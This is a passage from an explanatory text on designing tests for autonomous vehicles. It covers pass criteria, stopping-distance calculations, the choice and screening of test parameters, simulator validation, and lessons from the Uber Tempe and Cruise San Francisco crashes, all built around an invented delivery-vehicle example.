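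To judge perception, the team also needs to know what was there. Porter and colleagues give the example of a system that reports a tank in the trees at 13:09, which testers can check only if they know where every tank was then. They also warn that an accuracy figure depends on how often the object is present. Suppose the delivery vehicle's software detects 99 of 100 pedestrians in a test and raises a false alarm in 5 of 100 cases with no pedestrian, for an accuracy of 97%. If a pedestrian steps out from behind only one van in 1,000, then over 100,000 vans the vehicle will brake for 99 pedestrians and will also brake about 5,000 times when no pedestrian is there.

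### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if the observed behaviour was correct. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a test as a combination of the subject, its environment, its task and an oracle. The oracle returns 1 if the actual behaviour matches the expected behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. This is easy for a function that adds two numbers. For the delivery vehicle, braking, steering around the pedestrian and having slowed down earlier might all be correct, so there is no single expected behaviour to compare with. Birchler and colleagues report that this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, has no fully automated solution for autonomous systems, and that people still have to help judge safety and quality.

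A fixed threshold is the simplest pass criterion. For example, the team might require the vehicle to stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian. Anyone can apply this rule and get the same answer, but someone has to justify the 1 m, and the same threshold may be too strict in one test case and too lenient in another. Birchler and colleagues caution that safety metrics don't always match people's sense of what is safe. Passengers may accept a 1 m gap at walking pace but feel unsafe with the same gap after an emergency stop.

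Formally stated rules can take the situation into account, for example "whenever a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path and closer than 40 m, the vehicle starts braking within 0.5 seconds." A computer can check such a rule against every moment of a recording. Middleton describes software that turns written requirements into logical code and checks them for consistency, which should help to catch contradictions such as requiring the robot arm to grasp a tool without touching any object. The rules still need exact definitions of terms such as "in the path", and they can conflict in real traffic. The vehicle may have to cross the centre line to leave a pedestrian enough room, so the team has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Even a vehicle that obeys every rule can drive badly in a situation that no rule covers.

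Sometimes nobody can say what the right behaviour is in one case, but it is clear how the behaviour in two cases should compare. The team can then test that comparison, which software testers call metamorphic testing. For example, the delivery vehicle should brake in the same way for a pedestrian in a red coat as for one in a blue coat, and it shouldn't stop closer to her when she becomes visible from further away. If either comparison fails, the behaviour is wrong in at least one of the two cases, even if the team can't say which. Because results vary between runs, the team should compare repeated trials of each case. The method can miss faults that affect both cases equally, so a vehicle that never brakes would pass the coat comparison.

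Another option is to compare the vehicle with a competent person in the same situation. The stopping example shows why this can be necessary and how much the comparison depends on the person chosen.

### When no vehicle could have stopped

A vehicle travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of *v t* during its reaction time *t*. If it then brakes at a steady rate *a*, it covers a further *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The stopping distance is therefore:

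*v t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, this comes to 31.1 m. The other speeds in the invented example give:

| Speed | Stopping distance on a wet road | Tested distances at which the vehicle can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.6 m | 10, 20, 30 and 40 m |
| 30 km/h | 12.8 m | 20, 30 and 40 m |
| 40 km/h | 21.0 m | 30 and 40 m |
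| 50 km/h | 31.1 m | 40 m |

At 50 km/h, the vehicle can't stop within 10 m even on a dry road, and on a wet one braking alone takes 24.1 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, it can't stop in time in six of the 16 pairs of speed and distance, which account for 48 of the 128 wet-road combinations. In those cases "no contact" is a faulty criterion, because even a perfect vehicle would fail it unless the pedestrian moved out of the way.

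The criterion is too lenient at the other end of the table. At 20 km/h, the vehicle takes 7.2 seconds to cover the 40 m to the pedestrian, who walks 10 m in that time at 1.4 m/s. She would probably be across before the vehicle arrived, so a vehicle that never detected her would pass.

Sparrow and colleagues recommend that when a system performs badly, testers should ask whether good performance was possible in that environment. They compare such a system to a radar that detects targets by their movement. The radar should detect fast targets easily. For slow targets, missing fewer means accepting more false alarms, and the radar may be unable to distinguish stationary targets from some backgrounds. Only a failure to detect fast targets is clearly a defect that engineers can fix without giving something up.

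When contact is impossible to avoid, the team can still use contact speed to tell better responses from worse ones. If it dropped these cases, it would learn nothing about how the vehicle behaves in them. When the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead, a vehicle doing 50 km/h hits her at 34 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and at 43 km/h with a reaction time of one second. Both results fail "no contact", although the difference could greatly affect how badly she is hurt.

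### No worse than a careful, competent driver

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that, according to UN News (2026), require automated driving systems to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft required a system both to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

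The adopted rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, set the same "competent and careful" standard, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. The UN regulation covers both goods and passenger vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so it would probably apply to a real version of the delivery vehicle. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, perhaps because the two regulations take effect at different times.

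The "competent and careful" driver standard doesn't specify a reaction time or a braking rate, and a team needs both to use it in a trial. Suppose the team assumes a driver who reacts in 1 second and has the same brakes as the delivery vehicle. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with the pedestrian appearing at 30 m, this driver would hit her at 29 km/h. The vehicle, which reacts in 0.5 seconds, would hit her at about 10 km/h and pass. If the team assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would hit her at 39 km/h, and a much worse vehicle could pass. Whoever chooses the reaction time therefore sets the pass mark, and should have to justify the choice with data on real drivers.

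The Department of Defense also notes that a relevant human standard may not exist, that some standards need an expert to interpret them, and that standards can be hard to adapt to machines with new capabilities.

The comparison also depends on when it starts. If it starts when the pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, with both the assumed driver and the vehicle doing 50 km/h, the driver hits her at full speed before braking and the vehicle hits her at 47 km/h. The vehicle counts as "no worse", but a careful driver would have been going slower past a van that hid the pavement. To stop within 10 m on a wet road, the driver, with a 1-second reaction time, would have to slow to about 21 km/h, and the vehicle, which reacts faster, to about 26 km/h.

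So a comparison that starts when the pedestrian appears covers competence but leaves out most of the care. According to El Comercio's *Autos sin conductor*, the stated aim of the UN rules is that automated vehicles shouldn't cause foreseeable and avoidable accidents. When the pedestrian is 10 m away, the collision can no longer be avoided, though it was both foreseeable and avoidable a few seconds earlier.

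The delivery company could handle this with two pass criteria. As the vehicle approaches a parked van, it must be moving slowly enough that the assumed driver could stop within the visible distance. After a pedestrian appears, the vehicle must not hit them at a higher speed than the assumed driver would have, starting from the same position and speed. The first criterion works only if the vehicle sets its own speed. If the test crew fixes the speed at 50 km/h, the trial can show how well the vehicle brakes, but not whether it would have slowed down for the van.

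## How are the test parameters and their ranges chosen?

The delivery vehicle's speed is a parameter if the crew fixes it at 50 km/h, but something the team measures if the vehicle chooses its own speed beside the van. So the team has to decide which conditions to list and what to do with each one during the trials.

### Finding the candidates

The stated operating conditions are the natural place to start. If the company says its vehicle will work on streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, in rain but not in snow, each phrase suggests a parameter and often one end of its range. But operating conditions change. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for US roads with full pavement markings, which might later have to drive on the left in the United Kingdom or on unmarked roads. A team that had only seen marked roads might not think of markings as a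 parameter.

Experts can add conditions that nobody wrote down, and a cause diagram helps organise their discussion. The team writes the bad outcome, such as "vehicle touches pedestrian", on one side of a page and draws a branch for each group of possible causes. Worn tyres, a heavy load and a dirty camera might go on the vehicle's branch, and clothing and height on the pedestrian's. A branch that stays empty probably needs more thought.

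PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, produced a more general checklist, a model with six layers. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes the model as covering factors from road geometry to weather. The layers are the road, roadside structures such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. The five parameters in the invented example cover only the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian, and light and weather. Working through the layers would lead the team to ask about roadworks and maps too.

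Hazard analysis starts from what the machine can do wrong. The Department of Defense recommends one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for test planning. The analyst takes each command the system can give and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. For example, a vehicle might end a "brake" command too soon if a pedestrian falls and the sensors can no longer detect her below the bonnet. The team can therefore add the pedestrian's height above the ground as a test parameter, which someone thinking only about stopping distances might never suggest.

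Accident records contain combinations of conditions that have caused harm, but most of these accidents involve human drivers, whose mistakes differ from a machine's. Recordings of ordinary driving are better for learning which conditions are common and how widely each parameter varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe a method that extracts the paths of road users from recordings of city traffic and automatically groups similar ones, which reveals common types of scene and duplicates. The result still depends on what the recording vehicle's sensors could detect. For example, a pedestrian who stayed hidden behind a van until the recording vehicle had passed would be missing from the data.

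None of these methods can prove that a list is complete. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) combined a review of 45 papers with a focus group and interviews with people in industry, and concluded that it was unclear how engineers could define a scenario that includes everything relevant. The best a team can do is use several methods that miss different things, including at least one that doesn't rely on the designers' own assumptions.

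### How far should each range reach?

A parameter's range should normally extend to the limits of the operating conditions and include the region where the outcome changes. On a wet road, the delivery vehicle needs between 6.6 and 31.1 m to stop, depending on its speed. Visible distances of 10 to 40 m therefore produce some cases where it can stop in time and some where it can't. If the team tested only distances of 35 to 40 m, a working vehicle would stop in time at every speed, and the team might conclude that speed makes no difference.

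The levels chosen for a parameter can also leave out important conditions. "Day" and "night" omit a low sun shining into the camera, which could be worse than either. The Department of Defense warns against identifying input variables in too little or too much detail. A single parameter called "weather", with the levels "good" and "bad", can't separate the effect of rain on the tyres from its effect on the camera. A separate parameter for the size of the raindrops would probably add many trials and little information.

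The team also has to check that a parameter level represents the same conditions on the track as on the street. Wetting the track with hoses makes the surface slippery, but no rain falls in front of the camera. Good results on that surface show that the vehicle can brake on a wet road, but they don't show whether it can detect a pedestrian in a downpour.

### What to do with each condition

Each condition on the list needs a role in the test, and the role affects what the team can conclude.

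| What the team does with the condition | Example | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Varies it on purpose | Vehicle speed | How the outcome changes between 20 and 50 km/h |
| Holds it constant | Software version 4.2 | How version 4.2 performs |
| Lets it vary and records it | Air temperature | Whether results differed on colder days, but not whether the cold was the cause |
| Treats it as noise | Small differences in how the dummy starts moving | How the vehicle performs on average across those differences |

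Holding a condition constant makes the results less scattered but narrows the conclusion. If the dummy wears a light coat in every trial, the team has no evidence about pedestrians in dark coats. This limit is easy to forget because a condition that never changes has no column in the results.

Recording a condition is better than ignoring it, but is no substitute for varying it on purpose. Nights are usually colder than days, so if the vehicle does worse in cold trials, the team may be unable to tell whether the cause was the temperature or the darkness.

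Treating a condition as noise means accepting it as part of the chance variation between trials. This is reasonable as long as the condition doesn't change in step with one of the parameters. Suppose the crew runs all its dry trials in the morning and all its wet ones in the late afternoon, when the sun is low. The wet trials might go badly because of glare. Running the trials in random order would prevent this, but the crew can't wet or dry the track between every two trials. The Department of Defense tells planners to allow for such limits on randomisation and on control of the factors. The delivery team could switch between dry and wet several times over a few days, at different hours, and record the angle of the sun.

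The right role for a parameter depends on the test question. To compare two software versions, the team might give the vehicle a 50 kg load in every trial, because differences in load would make the comparison less clear. To estimate how often the vehicle will fail in use, the team has to let the load vary as it does on real delivery routes.

### From a sentence to an exact case

Road-vehicle engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, as Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, explain. The invented example looks like this at each level:

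| Level | What it contains | The stopping example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of the delivery vehicle |
| Abstract | The same situation as formal rules a computer can process | The van stands beside the vehicle's lane; the pedestrian starts behind it, out of the vehicle's sight; she then enters the lane ahead of the vehicle |
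| Logical | Parameters with their ranges | Speed 20–50 km/h; visible at 10–40 m; walking speed 0.8–3 m/s; day or night; dry or wet |
| Concrete | One exact value for everything | 30 km/h; visible at 20 m; 1.4 m/s; night; wet |

In this concrete scenario, the vehicle needs 12.8 m to stop, so it should stop 7.2 m short of the pedestrian. To run the scenario, the crew also needs the van's length and position, the lane width and the pedestrian's starting point. The scenario becomes a test case when the team adds a pass criterion, such as stopping at least 1 m short of the pedestrian.

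The boundaries between the levels aren't strict. An older scheme has only three levels and leaves out the abstract one. Bartocci and colleagues' example of an abstract scenario, in which one car overtakes another, already includes ranges for where the overtaking car starts (10 to 20 m behind) and finishes (5 to 10 m ahead).

The levels let a team find where a test became narrower than intended. The sentence "a pedestrian steps out" covers a child sprinting at 5 m/s, but the range of 0.8 to 3 m/s does not. If the vehicle later fails to stop for a sprinting child, the team can trace the gap in testing to the step from words to ranges.

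Software can now carry out some of these steps. ROADLOGIC, the program Bartocci and colleagues built, takes an abstract scenario and works out a sequence of manoeuvres that fits it. It then simulates the movements and checks that the run matches the original description. A similar check would be useful in the stopping example. If a simulated pedestrian stops at the kerb, the vehicle will pass without touching her, but the run will not have tested the situation the team intended. The team should discard that run as invalid instead of counting it as a success.

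Several standards cover this work. SAE J3016 (April 2021 revision, cited by Mühlenstädt and Bause) defines the levels of driving automation and the term "operational design domain". ISO 34503 (2023) specifies how to describe operating conditions, and ISO 34501 (2022) defines the vocabulary of test scenarios. ASAM, an automotive standards body, publishes two languages for writing scenarios. According to Bartocci and colleagues, OpenSCENARIO DSL is for abstract scenarios and OpenSCENARIO XML is for concrete ones that a simulator can run. The broader safety standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also address how much of the operating conditions a test should cover.

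A test plan should state the edition of each standard it uses, because definitions change. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* (2022) does not take into account a new definition of "test scenario" in ISO 34501, which ASAM learned of while preparing the report.

### Conditions that matter because the system is autonomous

Unlike an ordinary vehicle, an autonomous vehicle may brake differently depending on its stored map. For example, the delivery vehicle might slow down beside the parked van only because its map marks a loading bay there. If engineers surveyed the test track the day before, the map will be more accurate than most maps of real streets. The team can account for this by making the map a parameter, with an up-to-date map as one level and a map with a known error as another.

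It is usually best to hold the software version and the rest of the configuration constant, unless the test is meant to compare versions.

A system's earlier experience matters if it keeps learning. Song and colleagues point out that the same input can then lead to different results. Suppose the delivery vehicle learns to slow down after a dummy has stepped out from behind the same van 50 times. If the crew runs the dry trials first and the wet ones later, the vehicle may seem to perform better in wet conditions.

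The team can prevent this by restoring the same saved state before every trial. It will then learn how the vehicle performs as delivered, but not how it performs after a year on the road. To learn that too, it would need to include experience as a parameter, with levels such as "new" and "after a year". The difference could be large. The Department of Defense warns that a learning component may forget its training for rare but important situations if they seldom come up in everyday use. For example, a vehicle might become worse at stopping for people who step out from behind a van if it hasn't encountered this for a year.

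Other people and machines also react to the system. A pedestrian may stop when she sees the vehicle coming, or hurry across because it has slowed down. Her walking speed then depends partly on the vehicle's behaviour, so the team can't set it in advance. It can instead set the rule she follows, such as "keeps walking" or "stops if the vehicle is less than two seconds away". The team should also record what she actually does. If it then analyses only the trials in which she kept walking, it may leave out the ones in which the vehicle's driving made her stop, and those may be the trials that show how the vehicle's behaviour affects people.

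### Combinations that can't happen

Some combinations of levels are impossible. Suppose the team adds rain to the invented example as a sixth parameter, with the levels none, light and heavy. The number of combinations rises from 256 to 768, but 256 of the 768 combine rain with a dry road, and excluding them leaves 512. The team should write the exclusion down as a rule so that others can check it. Somebody might object, for example, that the road under a railway bridge on the vehicle's route stays dry even in heavy rain.

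The team should exclude only cases that can't happen and keep rare or difficult ones in the table, including those in which no vehicle could stop in time.

Other conditions are possible in any combination but tend to occur together. In a city where most rain falls at night, street recordings will contain little daytime driving on wet roads, so the team will struggle to separate the effect of water from the effect of darkness. On a test track, the team can wet the road at noon. Being able to vary conditions independently is one of the main advantages of a designed test over recorded driving, but the results must be weighted by how common each combination is before the team can use them to estimate how often failures occur in use.

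### Screening and its dangers

The list is usually still too long. Screening is a small experiment to find the parameters that have little effect, so that the team can focus the main test on the others. The team typically gives each candidate parameter two levels and changes several parameters between trials in a planned pattern.

Laboratories do something similar to check whether their test methods are reliable. *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests*, an ASTM standard, describes how to vary factors in a method that are known to differ between laboratories. It states that varying them in a planned pattern is more efficient than running a separate experiment for each, and it recommends a moderate gap between the two levels of each factor. The delivery team could run the same kind of test on its track to check whether the results depend on the type of dummy or the crew that sets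 up the trial.

The main danger of screening is that it may drop two parameters that matter only in combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction. In the wet-night example, the vehicle fails 0.5% of the time on dry days, and this rate stays the same if the team changes only the light or only the road surface. A team that changed one condition at a time would therefore drop both parameters and never see the 20% failure rate on wet nights. If it tested all four combinations equally often, it would find an average failure rate of 10.25% at night and 0.5% by day, and likewise 10.25% on wet roads and 0.5% on dry ones, so it would keep both parameters.

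Even balanced averages can hide an interaction. Suppose the vehicle detects pedestrians by their contrast with the background, and fails at these invented rates:

| | Dark wall behind her | Light wall behind her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark coat** | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| **Light coat** | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| **Average** | 5.5% | 5.5% | |

The failure rate is ten times higher when the coat and the wall match, but neither has any effect on average, so a screening test that compared only averages would drop both.

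An interaction can also make an important parameter look minor. At 20 km/h, the delivery vehicle needs about 1.9 m more to brake on a wet road than on a dry one, but at 50 km/h it needs about 12 m more. If the team screened parameters at 20 km/h because slow trials are safer, it would greatly underestimate how much the road surface matters.

Small experiments can also miss large effects by chance. If the vehicle fails on 20% of wet nights, ten wet-night trials have an 11% chance of producing no failures.

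A team can reduce these risks by using physics or hazard analysis to list in advance the pairs of parameters that might act together, then testing every combination of values for each pair. It should also keep varying and recording every dropped parameter in the main test. If the dummies' coats still differ in colour, for example, the team may discover that dropping coat colour was a mistake, which it could not do if every dummy wore the same coat.

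### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crossing

Screening can only drop parameters that are already on the list. Two accidents show what can happen when engineers never consider a condition.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents.

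The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. But it did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. It also changed its classification of her several times, which left it unable to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. KPBS (2019) adds that the designers had not built the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. The investigation therefore found problems in more than one of the areas Sparrow and colleagues had suggested.

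These findings about the vehicle's design show why "at a crossing or away from one" should have been a test parameter, though they don't establish which cases Uber had tested. The vehicle could have performed perfectly in a test where every pedestrian used a crossing and still had this fault. A test team that took its conditions from the design documents would probably have repeated the designers' omission. Hazard analysis might have caught it, but according to Fortune (2019), the Uber unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

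Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is evidence about one concrete scenario. To find out whether Uber had fixed the general problem, testers would need to vary where pedestrians cross, how they move and what they are pushing or carrying.

### San Francisco: what happens after the first impact

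On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

The investigation Cruise commissioned produced two separate documents, according to Koopman (2024): a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis. The engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical work. It found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors: the taxi failed to detect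 where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. It classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

According to the recall file published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software either pulled over or kept the car still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It could choose the wrong response after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

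Each of these conditions could be a parameter, but only in a test that continues after contact. In the invented example, all 256 combinations end when the vehicle stops or touches the dummy, so none of them could reveal this kind of fault. The team would have to let the scenario continue for perhaps 30 seconds after contact, vary where the dummy lies after the impact, and record how far the vehicle moves while the dummy is in front of it or under it.

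A parameter for whether a person is standing or on the ground would cover accidents that the test team hadn't imagined. Few teams would have thought of a pedestrian thrown into the vehicle's path by another car, and it's easy to name the missing parameter after the accident. But a person could also end up on the ground in front of a vehicle by tripping, falling off a bicycle or being hit by the vehicle itself, and the same parameter would cover all of these cases.

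## When is a simulation model good enough to test with?

In simulation, a team can test collisions without damaging a vehicle or a dummy and run far more cases than it could on a track. But the results are useful only if the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one in the ways that matter to the test question. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) warns that a simulation can only approximate the actual system, however much a programme invests in it. Testers therefore need to find out how large the differences are and whether they matter.

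### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose the specification for the delivery company's simulator gives the invented vehicle a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 4.5 m/s² on a wet road. An engineer can use the stopping-distance formula to calculate by hand that the vehicle should stop from 50 km/h in 28.4 m. If the simulator also gives 28.4 m, the program does what its designers specified. Checking this is called verification. If a programmer had typed 0.05 seconds instead of 0.5, the simulator would have given 22.1 m, and the hand calculation would have exposed the mistake.

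Verification also covers errors from the method of calculation. For example, if a simulator checks for contact only every tenth of a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between checks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to estimate such errors and keep them too small to affect validation.

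Validation compares the model with reality. When the crew brakes the real vehicle on a wet track, it slows at only 4.0 m/s² and needs 31.1 m to stop. The simulator passed verification, but its stopping distance is wrong by 2.7 m. More verification would not have revealed this, because the error is in the specification.

Accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Validation can show that the simulator is wrong by 2.7 m, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The company's head of safety might accept the simulator for planning track trials but not as evidence for approving the vehicle.

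In the US military, a model accredited for one use must be accredited again for each new use in operational tests. The earlier work can make this quicker, because the team can concentrate on what has changed. The US Department of Defense notes that some services accredit general-purpose models for a whole class of applications, but even these models need accreditation for the specific use before a team can test with them.

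### The same model can be good enough for one question and not another

The error in the braking rate affects the wet-road cases as follows:

| Speed | Stopping distance in the simulator | Stopping distance on the track | Visible distance at which the simulator gives the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.2 m | 6.6 m | None |
| 30 km/h | 11.9 m | 12.8 m | None |
| 40 km/h | 19.3 m | 21.0 m | 20 m |
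| 50 km/h | 28.4 m | 31.1 m | 30 m |

When the pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of a vehicle doing 50 km/h, the simulated vehicle stops 1.6 m short of her, but the real one hits her at about 10 km/h. The simulator also wrongly predicts a stop at 40 km/h when she appears 20 m ahead. Each of these two pairs of speed and distance occurs with four walking speeds and two levels of light, so they account for 16 of the 128 wet-road combinations. In the other 112, the simulator correctly predicts whether the vehicle can stop in time.

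If the company wants to know how often the vehicle will hit someone, this simulator isn't good enough, because all 16 errors make the vehicle look safer than it is.

But suppose the company wants to know how much a software update shortens the stopping distance by cutting the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h the answer is 2.8 m whether the vehicle brakes at 4.0 or 4.5 m/s², so the simulator gives the right answer despite its braking error. The team must record the distance in metres, though. If it records only whether there was contact, the simulator will show no benefit in the 30 m case, because the simulated vehicle stops in time with either version. The real vehicle on the track stops in time only with the new version.

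No simulation model matches reality in every respect, and engineers can judge a model only against its intended purpose. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, therefore prefer the term "sufficiently valid" to "valid". Engineers also don't need the most detailed model available, because unnecessary detail slows the simulation without improving the answer to the test question.

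### How to validate a model

The US Department of Defense recommends a nine-step procedure from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Like the design of the test itself, the procedure starts with a statement of the intended use, followed by the measures and the parameters. The delivery company might write: "We will use the simulator to predict whether the vehicle stops before touching a pedestrian, on wet and dry asphalt, at 20 to 50 km/h." The measure to compare is the stopping distance, and the parameters include speed and road surface.

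The team next sets the tolerable error, before it sees any comparison with reality. It can work this out from the cases it wants to predict. In the simulator's results, the narrowest margin is at 40 km/h on a wet road with 20 m of visibility, where the vehicle stops 0.7 m short. If the simulated stopping distances are wrong by less than 0.7 m, none of the outcomes will change, so the team might allow an error of 0.5 m in the average. The European Commission lets the manufacturer choose the figure, but the manufacturer must justify it for the test objective.

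The team then collects real data that it didn't use to tune the model. Tuning, or calibration, means adjusting the model's numbers until its results fit measurements. Suppose the engineers make the simulator match the 31.1 m result but change the wrong number, raising the reaction time to 0.69 seconds and leaving the braking rate at 4.5 m/s². The simulator now gives exactly 31.1 m at 50 km/h on a wet road, so it would match the same trials perfectly. New trials would reveal the mistake, because the simulated stopping distance is 0.6 m too long at 20 km/h on a wet road and 2.7 m too long at 50 km/h on a dry road.

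The team should compare the spread of the two sets of results as well as their averages. Suppose the team corrects the braking rate instead, so that the simulator and the track both give an average of 31.1 m. The track results typically vary by 1.2 m either side of that average, while the simulator results vary by only 0.3 m. If the pedestrian appears 33 m ahead, the simulated vehicle will practically always stop in time, but the real vehicle will hit her in about 6% of trials if the track results follow a bell curve.

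Engineers often compare the two using a statistical test with the null hypothesis that there is no difference. With few trials, such a test can easily miss a bad model. If the team had made only three track trials of the original simulator, with the same average and spread, the 95% confidence interval for the error would run from −0.3 m to 5.7 m. Because the interval includes zero, the test would find no significant difference, although the simulator is wrong by 2.7 m. With a thousand trials, the same test would probably reject a simulator that was wrong by only 10 cm, which is well within the tolerance.

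A better check is whether the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerable error. Even if the simulator's average matched the track's exactly, the team would need about 25 trials to show the error was at most 0.5 m. The US Department of Defense tells teams to estimate before they start how much data they will need. It also says these statistical tests should guide but not replace the decision about a model.

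The team also has to work out how uncertain the simulator's predictions are. It lists the uncertain inputs, calculates how much each could change the result, and judges whether the change matters. Suppose the average braking rate on wet roads could be from 3.7 to 4.3 m/s², depending on the state of the tyres. The stopping distance from 50 km/h could then be from 29.4 to 33.0 m, so the team can't tell from the simulation whether the car would stop before reaching the pedestrian who appears 30 m ahead.

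Some of this uncertainty comes from chance differences between trials, and the team can measure it better by repeating the same trial. The rest comes from what the team doesn't know. If nobody has measured the brakes with worn tyres, for example, more trials with new ones won't help. The European Commission requires manufacturers to consider both kinds of uncertainty and to add safety margins where needed. The delivery company could count a simulated stop as a success only if the vehicle stops at least 2 m short, because the worst-case stopping distance in this range is about 2 m longer than predicted.

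The team uses the results to map the model's validity domain, which can have gaps. The simulator with the wrong reaction time is accurate to within 0.5 m on wet roads at 10, 40 and 50 km/h, but not at 20 or 30 km/h. A team that checked only the slowest and fastest speeds would wrongly conclude that the simulator was accurate enough at all speeds in between.

Finally, the team records where others may and may not use the model. For the repaired simulator, the team might allow wet and dry level asphalt at 20 to 50 km/h with tyres in good condition, and exclude snow, ice, worn tyres and steep hills. It should also exclude everything after the vehicle touches the pedestrian, unless it has checked that too, because a simulator that predicts stopping distances well may be useless for predicting whether the vehicle would drag someone.

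### Sensors, vehicle, surroundings and people

A driving simulator combines several models, and a team that compares only the final outcomes may not find out which one is wrong. The European Commission lists sensor models (for cameras, radar and laser scanners), a vehicle model (steering, brakes and powertrain) and an environment model (roads, weather and interaction with other road users). It is useful to separate the road users from the rest of the environment, because they react to the vehicle. In the invented example, each model could be wrong in a different way:

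| Model | Possible error | What the team can compare with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The simulated camera doesn't show street lamps reflected in the wet road | How often and how early the software detects the pedestrian |
| Vehicle | The simulated brakes are too strong | Speed and position throughout the stop |
| Surroundings | The simulated van is lower than real ones, so her head shows above it | The distance at which she becomes visible |
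| Other road users | The simulated pedestrian never hesitates | How often real people stop, hurry or turn back, and when |

Errors in the vehicle model are the easiest to deal with, because the engineers can calculate stopping distances at untested speeds and check a few of them.

Sensor models are harder to check. The vehicle's software may react to details that people don't notice, as the stop-sign detector did with a shade of red. A simulated street that looks realistic to an engineer may therefore lack something the software relies on, or contain something that makes detection too easy. The team has to give the software real and simulated images of the same scenes and check whether it responds the same way to both. A software update can change which details it relies on, so the team may have to repeat this check after an update even if the simulator hasn't changed.

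The team can survey a street and compare the measurements with the simulated street. But the result applies to that street on that day, and gives little evidence of how accurate the simulation would be for a street with taller vans or new roadworks.

Pedestrians are difficult to model because there is no single correct way for them to behave, so the team can only compare how often simulated and real pedestrians do particular things. The team also has to decide whether simulated pedestrians should react to the vehicle. In open-loop testing, the simulator replays a recording of a real pedestrian, who moves the same way whatever the vehicle does. If she slowed down in the recording because a different car was approaching quickly, she will slow down in the simulation even if the delivery vehicle has already stopped. In closed-loop testing, she responds to the delivery vehicle, but a model generates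 her response, and that model also needs to be validated.

A simulator can be inaccurate even when each of its models is accurate. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* that connecting several simulation programs can introduce effects that no single model contains, such as a delay when two computers exchange data. If the simulated brakes received their command 0.1 seconds late, the stopping distance at 50 km/h would be 1.4 m longer. Engineers therefore have good reason to validate the complete simulator as well as its parts.

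### Which cases belong on which test bench?

Teams have several kinds of test bench between pure simulation and a real road. With software in the loop, the vehicle's software runs on an ordinary computer and everything around it is simulated. With hardware in the loop, engineers connect a real component to the simulation, such as the controller that operates the brakes. With the vehicle in the loop, a real vehicle drives on a track or test stand but responds to a partly virtual environment, so a simulated pedestrian can step out in front of it without danger. On a test track, the vehicle and its surroundings are real and usually only the pedestrian is a dummy.

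Steimle and colleagues argue that these categories are too broad for assigning test cases, because two simulations of the same kind can contain very different models. Instead, they assign each test case to a test bench configuration, which is the exact combination of models, equipment and settings used to run it. In one of their examples, a test bench has two models of how a vehicle moves, a simple single-track model and a more complex double-track model. The single-track model might be good enough for braking in a straight line on an even surface. If the vehicle swerves with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on dry asphalt, the team would need a model that treats the two sides separately.

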